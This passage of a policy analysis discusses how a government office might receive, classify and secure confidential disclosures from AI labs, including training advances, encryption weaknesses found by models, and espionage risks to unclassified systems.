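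CSET suggests that CAISI or the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, could receive sensitive disclosures and pass them to the agencies that need them. In one of CSET's examples, the office forwards a report of growing cyberattack abilities to the Department of Homeland Security, which is better equipped to protect the information and act on it. Such an office could also sort disclosures between the two tracks. A civilian office would have less reason than the NSA to keep a flaw for its own use, but might be slower to recognize a dangerous one.

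#### A staffing and computing summary

Suppose a lab reports in its summary that it has 1,000 researchers and spends 40% of its computing power on research that AI systems largely run. A competitor or a foreign government would like to know this, but nothing in the summary is on the list of information to be classified, so it would stay confidential but unclassified.

Officials could read the lab's report without clearances, and the lab could publish the same figures the next day, even if officials classified an analysis that drew on them. The design handles this case well if the agency has enough security to protect the reports.

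#### A new training method

A method that cuts the cost of training tenfold is a much harder case. It is not a weapon or a flaw, so by default it would also be kept confidential rather than classified. Yet a leak could do lasting damage, because a rival could start using the method almost at once.

The agency could reduce this risk by not collecting the method. To judge how fast AI is advancing, officials need to know that training has become ten times cheaper and whether that result is reliable, but they do not usually need to know how to repeat it. Cleared or vetted reviewers could watch the lab run a comparison in its own offices and report only the result, so the government would hold no copy of the method that could be stolen.

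Adding "major training advances" to the list would be a mistake in most cases, though some officials would still want to. Nobody can say in advance which advances are major, and labs would have a reason to describe their best work as minor. If officials believed that a particular method posed an exceptional danger, they could ask Congress for a specific power or negotiate with the lab. Either route would be slow, perhaps too slow if the danger were real, but accepting that risk is meant to keep labs willing to report.

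#### A weakness in widely used encryption

If a model finds a practical attack on encryption that protects banks and hospitals, the working details belong on the list. Few people would need the attack itself, so restricting it would keep little useful information from the public.

The warning should remain unclassified so that the owners of vulnerable systems can act on it. Officials could first tell the companies that maintain the most important software, then publish the advice on a fixed date. They could declassify the attack once most owners have moved to safer encryption.

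Deciding who may work on a disclosed attack is difficult because full classification could keep a foreign researcher who found it from helping to repair the damage. A category like Safeguards Information would fit better than ordinary classification. It could require a background check that is much faster than a clearance and that foreign researchers could pass, and still make leaks a crime. Researchers would temporarily lose the freedom to publish the attack, so the law would need a short time limit and quick access to a court. Anthropic and OpenAI are already withholding their own findings voluntarily, so the restriction would matter most for a discoverer who refused to do the same.

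### Espionage against unclassified systems

Critics of confidential reporting can point out that foreign spies have repeatedly broken into unclassified government systems. In 2015, the government discovered that hackers had stolen background investigation records on about 21.5 million people, including many completed clearance questionnaires. In 2023, Chinese hackers got into the unclassified email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who ran the department that now houses CAISI. In January 2024, hackers broke into a federal system that held chemical plants' security plans, though officials found no evidence of data theft.

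Classified networks are usually separate from the internet, their users have clearances, and leaking from them can bring a much longer prison sentence than the one year the Trade Secrets Act allows. An agency that gathered secrets from every major lab on an ordinary office network would give China's intelligence services an obvious target.

Information can be legally unclassified and still get strong technical protection. An agency could keep the most sensitive reports on computers with no internet connection, in a locked room, and admit only readers who had passed a background check. This would be less convenient than email but would not require classifying the reports. The penalty for leaks could also be higher, as the rules on Safeguards Information show. These security requirements only work if someone enforces them, and Mitch and colleagues found weak enforcement in several other industries.

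Classification also doesn't protect the original information, which stays on the lab's own computers. If spies can steal a training method from the lab, securing the government's copy does little good. Classified systems leak too. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools, and other attackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

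The critics are still right about some disclosures. A determined intelligence service would probably find it easier to break into a state emergency office than into an NSA network. That is a good reason to keep working attacks out of ordinary government systems and to leave training methods at the labs. It is a weaker reason to classify staffing figures, since a foreign government would learn from a stolen summary how fast a lab is moving but not how to catch up. Agencies can also hold less information. CSET notes that newer privacy techniques let outsiders examine AI systems without exposing the company's intellectual property, so some reviewers may be able to check a lab's claims without taking a copy of anything valuable.
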